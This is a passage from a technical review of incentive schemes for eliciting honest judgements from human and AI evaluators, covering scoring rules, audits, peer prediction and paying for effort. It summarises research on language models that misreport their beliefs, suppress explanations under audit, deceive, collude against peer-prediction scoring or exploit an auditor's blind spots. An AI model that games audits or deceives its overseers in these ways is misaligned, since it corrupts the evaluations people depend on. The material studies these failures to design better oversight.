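Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men were more confident than women about their performance and that this helped explain why more men chose to compete. The result held when participants did not see the figures, but the reported gap in confidence disappeared when they did.

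Later studies disagree about how general the problem is. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the pull toward 50%. Sun (2022) found in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that explaining the incentives of a BDM mechanism also increased false reports, although participants spent just as long on the task. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honesty.

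Healy and Kagel got different results. They had people answer questions alone and in teams of two, then read the teams' chats for signs of attempts to manipulate the payment. The price list and the lottery-paid Brier rule each had 122 participants, and another 63 participants saw no figures. On an easy question with a correct answer of 60%, between 92% and 97% of people working alone in each group answered correctly. On a coin flip, the share was 85% under the Brier rule, 92% with the price list and 94% without figures. In the chats, 8 of the 61 teams using the Brier rule departed from a belief they had stated, compared with 3 of 61 using the price list.

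They suspect that the screen design explains much of the difference. The Pittsburgh participants moved a slider while the payment figures changed beneath it, whereas Healy and Kagel's participants typed in a number. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the scale of the payments, and Healy and Kagel do not call their result a failed replication. The safest reading is that displaying payoffs beside every answer can do serious harm, and no study here shows much benefit from it.

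Healy and Kagel also tried the straight-line rule on 60 people, paying them in chances of winning a prize. Anyone who believed an event was 60% likely would have done best by reporting 100%, but about 90% of those working alone reported 60%. Much of the honesty in these experiments therefore seems to come from habit or a dislike of lying rather than from the formula. Similarly, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which methods with carefully designed incentives did not always produce better data than simply asking people.

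For a principal hiring human evaluators, Healy and Kagel recommend using the price list, explaining it in the instructions but not on the answer screen, and telling evaluators that honesty maximises their expected earnings. This relies on evaluators trusting what they are told. In the Pittsburgh version without figures, participants could ask for the exact payment rule at the end, and only one of the 60 did. A contractor who judges thousands of answers has more time to learn what each report pays, like the participants who became less honest as they received feedback.

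Evaluators also have to believe that the principal will carry out the rule. If they expect to be paid their score only half the time, and a fixed fee otherwise, honesty is still best as long as the chance of being scored does not depend on the report or the answer. But a lie then lowers their expected pay by only half as much as it would if they were always paid their score.

### Do language models act on the probabilities they state?

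Economists can usually assume that people prefer more money to less. It is much less clear what goals a language model has, or whether a promised score matters to it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a model's stated probabilities without assuming any particular goal. It checks whether the model's decisions could have come from a roughly rational decision-maker who held those beliefs.

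The researchers used four medical tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They gave patient descriptions to three models from 2025: GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Each task had 200 cases, and they repeated each case five times.

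If a stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, the model's decision should add nothing to it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% for two groups of patients but diagnoses heart disease mostly in the group that turns out to have it. The probability must then have left out some of the model's information. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted the true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, an average improvement of zero was within the margin of error.

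Another test was whether the models' decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and another 6 were consistent with a weaker version of the pattern. The remaining combination, Llama on the fever task, violated it.

Yamin and colleagues also looked for incoherent beliefs. If a model gives a 20% chance of diabetes for patients who exercise and 40% for those who do not, its estimate for a patient whose exercise habits it does not know should lie between the two, at a point that depends on how likely it thinks the patient is to exercise. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

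The experiment closest to a payment rule changed only the prompt. Before asking for the probability, the researchers told the model that they would evaluate its estimate by the squared difference from the true outcome (the Brier penalty) and asked for its best estimate. They then measured how far its answers moved from its answers to the ordinary prompt.

| Model | Spread of answers to the ordinary prompt (standard deviation) | Typical difference between the two prompts (root mean square) |
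|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, announcing the Brier rule changed the answers no more than asking the same question again would have. These models may already have been giving their best estimates, or the announcement may have given them no reason to change, since the scores had no consequences for them. Llama's answers moved by about 22 percentage points, far more than their usual variation, which shows that the wording affects them. But the comparison measures only how far the answers moved, not whether they came closer to what the model believed.

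A principal can recalibrate the reports, for instance by reading every 80% as 65% if such answers are correct 65% of the time. This does not fully solve the problem, because recalibration cannot separate two cases to which the model gave the same number. When Yamin and colleagues tried a correction of this kind, the decisions still contained information that the corrected probabilities lacked.

Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass the tests. It would only have to make its decisions as if the false probabilities were its real beliefs.

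## Settling the score when the truth is costly or missing

A scoring rule needs an outcome, and finding the outcome can cost more than paying for the evaluator's judgement. A specialist may need an hour to check whether an AI system's medical answer was correct. For a matter of taste, or a forecast about the next decade, nobody can establish the outcome in time to pay the evaluator.

### Auditing at random

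An audit finds out the truth about an output so that the principal can score the report on it. Suppose the principal audits one report in ten, chosen at random, pays ten times the score for each audited report, and pays nothing for the others. Under full auditing, an honest evaluator who believes 70% expects 0.79 of the stake. Under random auditing they expect 0.1 × 10 × 0.79, which is also 0.79. The expected payment for every other report is unchanged too, so the honest report is still the best one, and claiming 80% still lowers the expected payment by 0.01 of the stake. In general, a principal who audits with probability ε divides the score for each audited report by ε, so the expected loss from lying doesn't shrink as audits become rarer.

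The drawback of sparse auditing is that pay varies much more. With a 10-dollar Brier stake and full auditing, this evaluator receives 9.10 dollars if the answer is correct and 5.10 if it is not. With one audit in ten, the evaluator receives nothing for an unaudited item and either 91 or 51 dollars for an audited one. The standard deviation of the payment rises from 1.83 to 24.40 dollars. Over 1,000 independent items, the evaluator expects 7,900 dollars either way, with a standard deviation of about 58 dollars under full auditing and 770 under sparse auditing.

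Most of this variation comes from multiplying a part of the payment that doesn't depend on the report. The principal can instead pay 7.50 dollars for every report and, after an audit, add ten times the difference between the score and 7.50. The honest evaluator then receives 7.50 without an audit, 23.50 after an audit that finds the answer correct, and −16.50 after one that finds it wrong. The average is still 7.90, and the standard deviation falls to 5.92. But evaluators must be able to pay fines, which reach 67.50 dollars for someone who was certain and wrong.

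In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same weighting for groups of six language-model agents, each of which reports the probability that its own contribution is relevant. At a 10% audit rate, the variance of payments was 15.4 times the full-audit level in a web-search task and 30.1 times in a database-repair task. The platform audited nobody in a little over half of the rounds, as expected when each of six agents has a 90% chance of escaping an audit (0.9⁶ ≈ 53%).

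Larger stakes also bring back some of the distortion from risk aversion. With a one-dollar stake, the evaluator with square-root utility and 100 dollars of other money reported a 70% belief as 69.96%. If the principal audits one report in ten and multiplies the stake by ten, the same evaluator reports 69.6%.

The principal should fix the audit probability before the reports arrive and make the draw afterwards, because an evaluator who knew which items would be audited could report honestly only on those. The draw also must not depend on whether the AI's answer is correct. Suppose users complain about every wrong answer, so the principal audits all the wrong answers but only a tenth of the correct ones. The principal pays the plain Brier score after an audit and a fixed fee otherwise. For an evaluator who believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct, the correct case has weight 0.7 × 0.1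 = 0.07 and the incorrect case 0.3, so the best report is 0.07/0.37, or 19%. If the principal knows both audit rates, dividing each score by the rate for that outcome makes honest reporting optimal again.

### When the report steers the audit

A principal who can afford few audits may want to spend them on the answers that evaluators approve, since those are the ones people will use. Suppose the principal audits a report of r with probability r and gives unaudited reports the full payment of 1. An evaluator with belief p then expects

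1 − r × [p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²].

The term in square brackets is the expected Brier penalty, and r is the probability that the evaluator faces it. For a belief of 70%, the payments are as follows.

| Report | Chance of an audit | Expected penalty if audited | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 1.000 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.37 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 70% | 0.21 | 0.853 |
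| 0.9 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.775 |

The penalty itself is still lowest for the honest report, but a lower report also reduces the chance of paying any penalty, and this second effect is stronger at every point on the scale. An evaluator therefore does best by reporting 0, even if they think the answer is probably right. The only exception is an evaluator who is certain the answer is correct, who earns 1 from reporting either 0 or their honest belief. So the principal receives only zeros and audits nothing.

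*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models that explain their own answers. Five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families answered 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, which covered social bias, school mathematics and two kinds of multi-step question answering. Each model also rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. In a question about who is more likely to be hired, for example, one part is the candidates' race, gender and age. A part's true influence is how often replacing it changes the answer. The researchers estimated this influence from three replacements and penalized the model by the squared difference between its rating and the estimate.

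Three replacements give a noisy estimate, so if a part changes the answer half the time, an honest rating of 0.5 still receives an average penalty of 0.083. When the chance of an audit doesn't depend on the rating, this penalty is the same for every rating and doesn't affect which one the model gives. When the chance is proportional to the rating, the model can avoid the penalty by rating the part at 0.

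Zhang and colleagues first used the influences measured in 4,000 model answers to calculate the best ratings for an idealised agent that maximises only its expected score.

| Audit rule | Truthful ratings | Suppressed to 0 | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the rating | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, plus a bonus for audited parts the agent had claimed | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
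| Independent of the rating | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bonus was meant to discourage silence, but it led the agent to claim influence for parts that had none. The same figure, 63.1%, appears in two rows, probably because about that share of the parts had no influence. If so, the "truthful" ratings under proportional audits were mostly zeros that happened to be right, and the agent hid the influence of nearly every part that had any.

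A mixed rule worked almost as well as full independence. When the principal spread 10% of the audit budget evenly over all the parts and divided the rest in proportion to the ratings, about 98% of the ratings were truthful. In a smaller sample, 98.4% were truthful under each of the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules.

The real models then chose from a menu of ready-made reports, including the truthful one, one with every rating at zero, and one with every rating high. In one version, the menu showed the expected reward beside each report, and the models were told to pick the highest. They overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional audits and the truth under independent audits, but this tests little more than whether they can read a table. In the other version, the models read only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the best choice, which is closer to what a deployed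 evaluator would face. They chose the truthful report much less often and adapted only weakly to the audit rule. In games of 20 rounds with a running score, however, the two strongest models suppressed more under proportional audits, and the gap appeared early, so a principal cannot count on evaluators failing to notice the incentive to suppress.

Whether a 10% floor is enough depends on how noisy the audits are. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the floor above which the truth beats a report of all zeros. Suppose two of five parts each change the answer half the time and the other three never do. The formula then gives a floor of 45% with three replacements per part, but only 8% with thirty. Even above that floor, a partly distorted report might beat the truth.

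For probability reports on single answers, the noise is as large as it can be, because the outcome is either 1 or 0. If the principal in the earlier example audits with probability 0.1 + 0.9r, an evaluator who believes 70% expects 0.847 from reporting honestly and 0.93 from reporting 0, so the floor of 0.1 is not enough to make honesty the better choice. Dividing the penalty by the audit probability that the report produced, as with random audits, solves this. The evaluator then expects 0.79 from honesty and 0.30 from reporting 0, exactly as under full auditing, and the principal can still direct most audits to the approved answers. The floor is still needed because the audit probability is now a divisor and cannot be zero. Even with the floor, a report of 0 on a correct answer brings a fine of ten times the stake when it is audited, which happens one time in ten.

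### Steering audits on purpose

Using the reports to decide what to audit can also save work, if the payments are designed for it. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) analyse students who grade an assignment as good or bad. A teaching assistant spot-checks some of the grades. A student whose grade matches the assistant's receives a reward, and a student who isn't checked receives nothing. Being audited can therefore benefit a student, whereas in the previous examples it could only hurt.

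In one example, 80% of assignments are good, the students and the assistant each see the true quality 90% of the time, three students grade each assignment, and the reward is 25 times the cost of reading an assignment. If every grade has the same chance of being checked, that chance must be 50% to make honest work a dominant strategy. Under the best rule that depends on the grade, the assistant checks about 10% of the students who report "good" and 29% of those who report "bad". Anyone guessing without reading would say "good", so the rule makes that guess less rewarding. The assistant then has to grade only 18% of the assignments.

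To reach this minimum, the principal must sometimes ignore a check it has already paid for. If the assistant has graded an assignment because one student called it bad, the principal uses that grade for only some of the students who called it good. Using it for all of them would make "good" a better guess, and the principal would need more checks overall to compensate.

To set the two rates, the principal has to know how common good work is and how accurate the graders are, whereas a random audit with a strictly proper score requires neither figure.

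### Auditors who make mistakes

A self-interested evaluator who is paid based on the auditor's verdict predicts that verdict rather than the truth. Suppose the auditor passes 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, because some errors are hard to spot. An evaluator who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be correct expects it to pass with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 78.5%, so 78.5% is the best report under the Brier rule. An evaluator who is sure the answer is wrong reports 40%.

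Yes/no verdicts also distort reports when the auditor is equally likely to err whichever answer is true. If the auditor is wrong one time in ten, an agent with a 70% belief will report 66%, and all reports move toward 50%. When the audit produces a number, errors that average out to zero do no harm. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) considers agents who state their own competence and take a test whose result is right only on average. Punishing every agent whose result falls short of their claim would punish honest agents who had bad luck. A payment of 2sx − x², where x is the claim and s is the test result, avoids this because its expected value is highest when the claim equals the average result.

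A small bias in the auditor gives the evaluator only a small incentive to misreport. Under the Brier rule, the most an evaluator can gain by reporting the probability that the auditor will pass an answer, instead of their own belief that it is right, is the square of the difference between the two. If the auditor errs at most 1% of the time, the gain is at most a ten-thousandth of the stake. Lu and colleagues call a rule ε-approximately proper if no false report ever gains more than ε. The lenient auditor is a serious problem by that measure, since an evaluator who knows an answer is wrong gains 0.16 of the stake by reporting a 40% chance that it is right.

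If the principal knows the error rates, it can correct for them. The simplest correction is to convert the reports afterwards: (0.785 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) builds the correction into the payment, so that evaluators can report their own beliefs. Let a be the share of correct answers that the auditor fails and b the share of wrong answers that the auditor passes. In place of the ordinary scores S(r, 1) and S(r, 0), the principal pays

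after a pass: [(1 − b)·S(r, 1) − a·S(r, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

after a fail: [(1 − a)·S(r, 0) − b·S(r, 1)] / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.40, a report of 70% earns 0.946 after a pass and 0.219 after a fail, compared with 0.91 and 0.51 under a perfect auditor. An evaluator who believes 70% expects a pass 78.5% of the time, and so still expects to earn 0.79, the same as with a perfect auditor. The wider gap between the two payments makes up for the verdict being less informative than the truth.

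*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project to predict which scientific findings would hold up. The project adopted this method because most of the findings would never be retested. According to the paper, the difficulty is finding a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known.

Those rates also have to be the same across all the kinds of answers that the evaluator can tell apart. Suppose the auditor passes 40% of wrong answers overall but 80% of persuasively written wrong answers. An evaluator who gives a persuasive answer a 70% chance of being correct expects it to pass 90.5% of the time, so their best report under the corrected payment is 92%. An AI evaluator that understands the auditor's weaknesses better than the principal does will overstate its confidence most on the answers that fool the auditor.

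### Scoring evaluators against each other

When no audit is possible, the principal can use peer prediction, which replaces the truth with another evaluator's report. Suppose 80% of an AI system's answers are correct, and two evaluators, working separately, each judge any answer correctly 90% of the time. They report "good" or "bad", and the principal pays each of them one dollar if their reports match.

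An evaluator who judges an answer good expects an honest colleague to agree 88% of the time, and one who judges it bad expects agreement 65% of the time. In both cases, an evaluator does best by reporting honestly if the colleague does, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium, and each earns 82 cents per answer on average. But if both say "good" every time without reading anything, each earns a dollar per answer. An honest evaluator paired with a colleague who always says "good" earns only 74 cents on average and would earn more by always saying "good" too.

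When errors are rarer, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. If 95% of answers are correct, an evaluator who judges an answer bad expects an honest colleague to agree only 36% of the time. The evaluator therefore expects to earn more by reporting "good", and the principal loses the warnings it most needs.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published a method in 2005 that restores the honest equilibrium with a scoring rule. The principal translates each report into a forecast of the colleague's report and scores the forecast. In this example, "bad" becomes a forecast that the colleague has a 36% chance of saying "bad", and "good" becomes a forecast that the chance is 10%. Under the Brier rule, an evaluator who judged the answer bad now loses about 0.064 of the stake by saying "good", provided the colleague is honest. But the principal must know the probabilities to translate the reports,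 and two evaluators who always say "good" still earn more than two honest ones, 0.99 of the stake against 0.89.

Even with the scoring rule, an evaluator with good judgement and no wish to deceive can have a reason to misreport if they doubt the other evaluators. A single evaluator facing an audit never has that reason.

### Getting dominance back

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) presents a form of peer prediction that makes honesty a dominant strategy. It requires at least twice as many similar tasks as there are possible answers, so yes/no questions need at least four.

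The principal divides the tasks into two batches. For each batch, it counts how often both evaluators said "good", how often both said "bad", and how often they disagreed in each direction. It multiplies the two agreement counts and subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts. It then pays each evaluator the result for the first batch times the result for the second.

Suppose the evaluators agree on "good" three times and on "bad" twice in the first batch, which gives 3 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 6. In the second batch, they agree on "good" twice, agree on "bad" twice and disagree once, which gives 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 4. Each evaluator receives 6 × 4 = 24 units. If either had said "good" throughout, both products within each batch would have included a zero, and both evaluators would have received nothing.

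The number calculated for each batch is a determinant. The determinant of a product of matrices is the product of their determinants, so misreporting multiplies the expected result by a fixed factor. If an evaluator reports a share a of their "good" judgements as "bad" and a share b of their "bad" judgements as "good", that factor is 1 − a − b, which lies between −1 and 1. With two batches, the expected payment is multiplied by the square of this factor, so an evaluator who reports 30% of their "bad" judgements as "good" keeps 0.7², or 49%, of it. The colleague's strategy contributes a separate factor that the evaluator cannot affect, so honesty is the best reply to every strategy the colleague might use.

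Earlier mechanisms with this property needed infinitely many tasks. They paid evaluators according to measures such as Shannon's mutual information. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no fixed number of tasks gives an unbiased estimate of mutual information, but a fixed number is enough for the square of Kong's determinant. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) offers a wider choice of payments with the same property.

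This dominance still allows other strategies to tie with honesty. An evaluator who always swaps "good" and "bad" earns as much as an honest one, because the swap only introduces a factor of −1, which disappears when squared. If the colleague's reports contain no information, every strategy, including honesty, earns zero on average.

Kong also assumes that the tasks look alike beforehand and are independent, that each evaluator uses the same strategy on all of them, and that evaluators do not communicate. At least one honest colleague's judgements must also be informative about the evaluator's own. A scoring rule with random audits needs none of these conditions.

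The assumption most likely to fail is that evaluators know nothing about a task except their judgement of quality. They can also see, for instance, whether an answer is long or short. Suppose half the answers are long, length is unrelated to correctness, and each batch contains four answers. If the two evaluators from the first example report honestly, they earn about 1.5 units on average. If they both say "good" to long answers and "bad" to short ones, they earn 9. If only one reports length, the honest one earns zero on average and would gain by reporting length too.

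### A few real checks against many peers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. If a mechanism pays evaluators only on the basis of one another's reports, and works without knowing how their judgements are distributed, then in some situations everyone earns more by reporting a feature that is easy to check, such as length or the number of grammatical mistakes, than by judging quality honestly. This is because the payments depend only on the reports, which don't show which feature of the answer they describe.

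Real checks solve this problem, and Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using them. In both, the principal checks a random share of the reports against a trusted grader's. One scheme uses peer prediction for the rest, and the other pays a fixed amount for them. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, the fixed-payment scheme needs no more checks than any mechanism of the first kind that they knew of, even though peer prediction uses extra information. The fixed-payment scheme also makes honesty a dominant strategy, while the other only makes it the equilibrium that pays everyone best.

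The two evaluators who match reports for a dollar show why. Suppose the trusted grader is also right 90% of the time, and both evaluators always say "good". An evaluator who becomes honest gains 8 cents on each checked report, because they match the trusted grader 82% of the time instead of 74%. They lose 26 cents on each unchecked report, because they no longer always match their colleague. They earn more by becoming honest only if the principal checks more than 76% of the reports. For both evaluators to earn more when both are honest than when both always say "good", the principal must still check 69%. If the principal instead pays a fixed amount for unchecked reports, an honest evaluator loses nothing on them, so checking any share of the reports is enough if judging takes no effort.

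Both schemes need more checks when evaluation takes effort, though a principal can make checks easier by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. Where the principal can establish the truth about even a small random sample of outputs, these results still favour doing so and leaving peer comparison out of the payment.

### Peer prediction with language models

For the hardest outputs, a developer may have no trusted grader. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, discussed earlier, scores language models in that situation. One model, the source, answers a question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability that a third model, the target, would give the answer it did, once before seeing the source's answer and once after. The source's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the estimate rises from 20% to 60%, the source scores ln 3, or about 1.10.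 The expert receives a logarithmic score for its estimates, and every participant takes a turn as source and as target.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all the participants and experts share one prior about how everyone's answers are related. Models trained on different data will not meet this condition exactly. A second theorem lets the priors differ, as long as they are independent draws from one population and do not differ without limit. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in that nobody can expect to gain more than ε by deviating from it. The theorem guarantees this with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

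16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ),

where A is the number of possible answers. I limits how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's, and L limits how far the priors can disagree, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose I and L are both 1, so that each kind of variation stays within a factor of about 2.7. With four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 1,500 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may do well enough, but the theorem does not promise it. The main experiments used about four participants and often a single expert.

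Those experiments tested models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters, all released by 2024, on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results. In one test they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. A 135-million-parameter expert was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy, and it did better than a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

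Direct judging distinguished honest from deceptive answers worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked at ratios above 100. According to the paper, this is because a weak expert cannot solve the problem alone and relies more on the source's answer, so a misleading answer damages its estimates more visibly.

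The results for single answers are uneven. The honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which expert and participant models were paired. The scores' correlation with correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, while direct judging by a 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. Scores and accuracy averaged by subject had a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These figures support using the method to rank models over many technical questions more than to pay for individual judgements.

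Collusion is the other weakness. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. Results were better with a much smaller expert, and participants who switched to deception while the others stayed as they were lowered their own scores on the whole, even in a mostly deceptive group. Equilibrium depends on that comparison, but a principal who rewards the highest scores in a mostly deceptive group could still reward deception.

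Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoid the problem of differing priors by sampling all the respondents from one model. They use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The further an answer's frequency exceeds the group's predictions, the more it earns. If 40% of the group says "false" when the typical prediction was 25%, each respondent who gave that answer earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, plus a proper score for their own prediction.

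After training on this reward, the model changed its answers to true/false questions under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the reward did not depend on knowing the correct answers. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that giving in to the user gets a lower reward than honesty when the group is large, assuming each sampled response behaves like a strategic agent with its own private signal. In their account, the reward draws out the model's own belief, so if training has left the model confidently wrong about a question, all of its samples will tend to share the error and the reward will not correct it.

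## Paying for careful work as well as honesty

A strictly proper rule gives evaluators a reason to report what they believe, but they can often form a belief without doing any work. An evaluator who knows that 80% of an AI system's answers are correct can honestly report 80% for every answer without reading any of them.

### What a check is worth to the evaluator

With a Brier stake of K dollars, this evaluator expects 0.84K per answer. Someone who checks each answer thoroughly enough to learn the truth can report 0% or 100% and receive K every time, so checking raises expected pay by 0.16K. If the evaluator values the work of checking an answer at 4 dollars, the stake must be at least 25 dollars to make checking worthwhile.

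When 98% of the answers are correct, an evaluator who doesn't check reports 98% and expects 0.9804K. A full check now adds only 0.0196K, so the same 4 dollars of work requires a stake of about 204 dollars, roughly eight times as much as before. Nearly all of the reward for checking comes from the rare errors. At that stake, confirming a correct answer raises the payment by 8 cents, while catching a wrong one raises it by 196 dollars.

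The evaluator who never checks the answers collects an average of 200 dollars per answer. The principal can subtract 200 dollars from every payment, but then an evaluator who mistakenly reports 0 for a correct answer owes the principal 200 dollars.

Most checks leave some doubt. Suppose a quick read of an answer moves the evaluator's belief from 80% to 90% three times in four, and to 50% otherwise. An honest evaluator expects to earn the height of the convex curve G at their belief, so the read is worth the average height of G at the new beliefs minus its height at the old one. For the Brier curve this is

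0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.84 = 0.03,

or 3% of the stake. Under the Brier rule, the value of a check always equals the variance of the belief it produces.

In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman notes that the value of a piece of news is a Bregman loss. An evaluator whose belief falls from 80% to 50% gains 0.09 of the stake by changing the report, the same amount they would lose by continuing to say 80%. Raising the stake therefore strengthens the incentives to look for news and to report honestly in the same proportion.

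The value of checking falls less steeply under the logarithmic rule as errors become rarer. When the share of correct answers rises from 80% to 98%, the value of a full check falls from 0.50 to 0.098 units, so the stake must grow about fivefold instead of eightfold.

### Rules built to reward effort

A principal who cannot raise the stake can change the shape of the curve. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020), Hartline, Li, Shan and Wu consider an evaluator who either makes one check or doesn't, and find the rule that makes the check most valuable when payments must stay within a fixed range. The best curve is a V whose two straight lines meet at the prior, here the evaluator's belief before checking.

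Such a rule amounts to a bet. If the prior probability that an answer is correct is 80%, the evaluator bets on whether the answer is more or less likely than that to be correct. A bet on "more" pays 0.25 if the answer is correct, and a bet on "less" pays 1 if it is wrong. A losing bet pays nothing. An evaluator who has not checked the answer expects 0.20 from either bet, while one who always knows whether the answer is correct earns 0.40 on average.

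The sharp bend works because bounded payments limit how much the curve can bend in total. A check adds value only if the curve bends somewhere between the beliefs it can lead to. Any informative check can move the belief to either side of the prior, so a bend at the prior rewards even weak evidence. The table gives the value of four checks when all payments lie between 0 and 1.

| Check | Brier rule | Rule bent at the prior |
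|---|---|---|
| Reveals the truth, prior 80% | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Reveals the truth, prior 98% | 0.0196 | 0.0200 |
| Moves 80% to 90% or 50% | 0.030 | 0.094 |
| Moves 80% to 85% or 75% | 0.0025 | 0.031 |

Bending the curve helps most when a check gives weak evidence, as a quick read usually does, and hardly helps with thorough checks of a very reliable system.

The bent rule is proper but not strictly proper, since an evaluator who believes 81% and one who believes 99% both do best by saying "more". A tiny change to the curve makes the rule strictly proper with almost no loss of effort. If the principal combined nine tenths of the bent rule with one tenth of the Brier rule, for example, the faintest clue in the table would still be worth 0.028. But an evaluator who believed 85% and reported 95% would lose only 0.001 of the stake on average, a tenth of the loss under the Brier rule.

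The principal also has to know the prior to choose where to bend the rule. Suppose the evaluator recognises a kind of answer that is correct 95% of the time, and a clue would move this belief to 90% or 100%. Both are above 80%, so under a rule bent at 80% the clue doesn't raise the evaluator's expected payment. The principal can use the Brier rule without knowing the prior. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* proves that if the best bent rule would make a check worth c, the Brier rule makes it worth at least c², and that no rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee more than 32c².

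Evaluators can often decide how much to check, for instance by testing an AI system as many times as they like. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model this with a coin of unknown bias. An expert can flip it at a fixed cost per flip, and then states the chance that one further flip will land heads. Each flip moves the estimate less than the one before, so the expert stops when the expected rise in G no longer covers the cost. With a Brier stake K, a cost c per flip and a true chance p of heads, that happens after about

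√(p(1 − p)K/c) flips.

If a test costs 10 cents, the stake is 1,000 dollars and the system succeeds 80% of the time, the expert runs about 40 tests and their estimate is typically off by 6 percentage points. Halving that error takes 160 tests, which requires raising the stake to 16,000 dollars.

Neyman and colleagues then compare rules that pay a perfectly informed expert the same amount on average and pay nothing to one who always says 50%. When flips cost little, the expected error exceeds the lowest possible by about 3% under the logarithmic rule, 10% under the Brier rule and 17% under the spherical rule. Because accuracy improves slowly with pay, the principal would have to pay about 12% more under the logarithmic rule and 48% more under the Brier rule to match the best rule's accuracy. The best rule here is smooth and strictly proper. The expert could hold any belief when deciding whether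 to flip again, so the curve has to bend everywhere.

### When the AI is almost always right

The eightfold stake for a 98% reliable system is an example of what Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, the pay needed to keep people checking it rises. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational company may then delay adopting the better system, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

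Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to a much wider range of payments. In their model, a worker sees the AI's answer to each task and submits either that answer or a correction. The AI is wrong with probability m. With effort e, between 0 and 1, the worker spots an error with probability d(e) and bears a cost c(e). The submitted answer is therefore wrong with probability m(1 − d(e)).

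Suppose the principal pays R dollars for each correct answer. Effort changes the pay only when the AI has made a mistake, so it raises the expected payment by R × m × d(e). In the paper's simplest example, d(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the worker's best effort is R × m. To get an effort of 0.8, the principal must pay 16 dollars per correct answer if the AI errs 5% of the time, 80 dollars if it errs 1% of the time, and 800 dollars if it errs 0.1% of the time. The effort costs the worker 32 cents in every case.

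The general theorem covers any payment that is never negative and rises with the number of correct answers. Such payments include bonuses for high accuracy and payments based on random spot checks or comparisons between workers. The proof has three steps.

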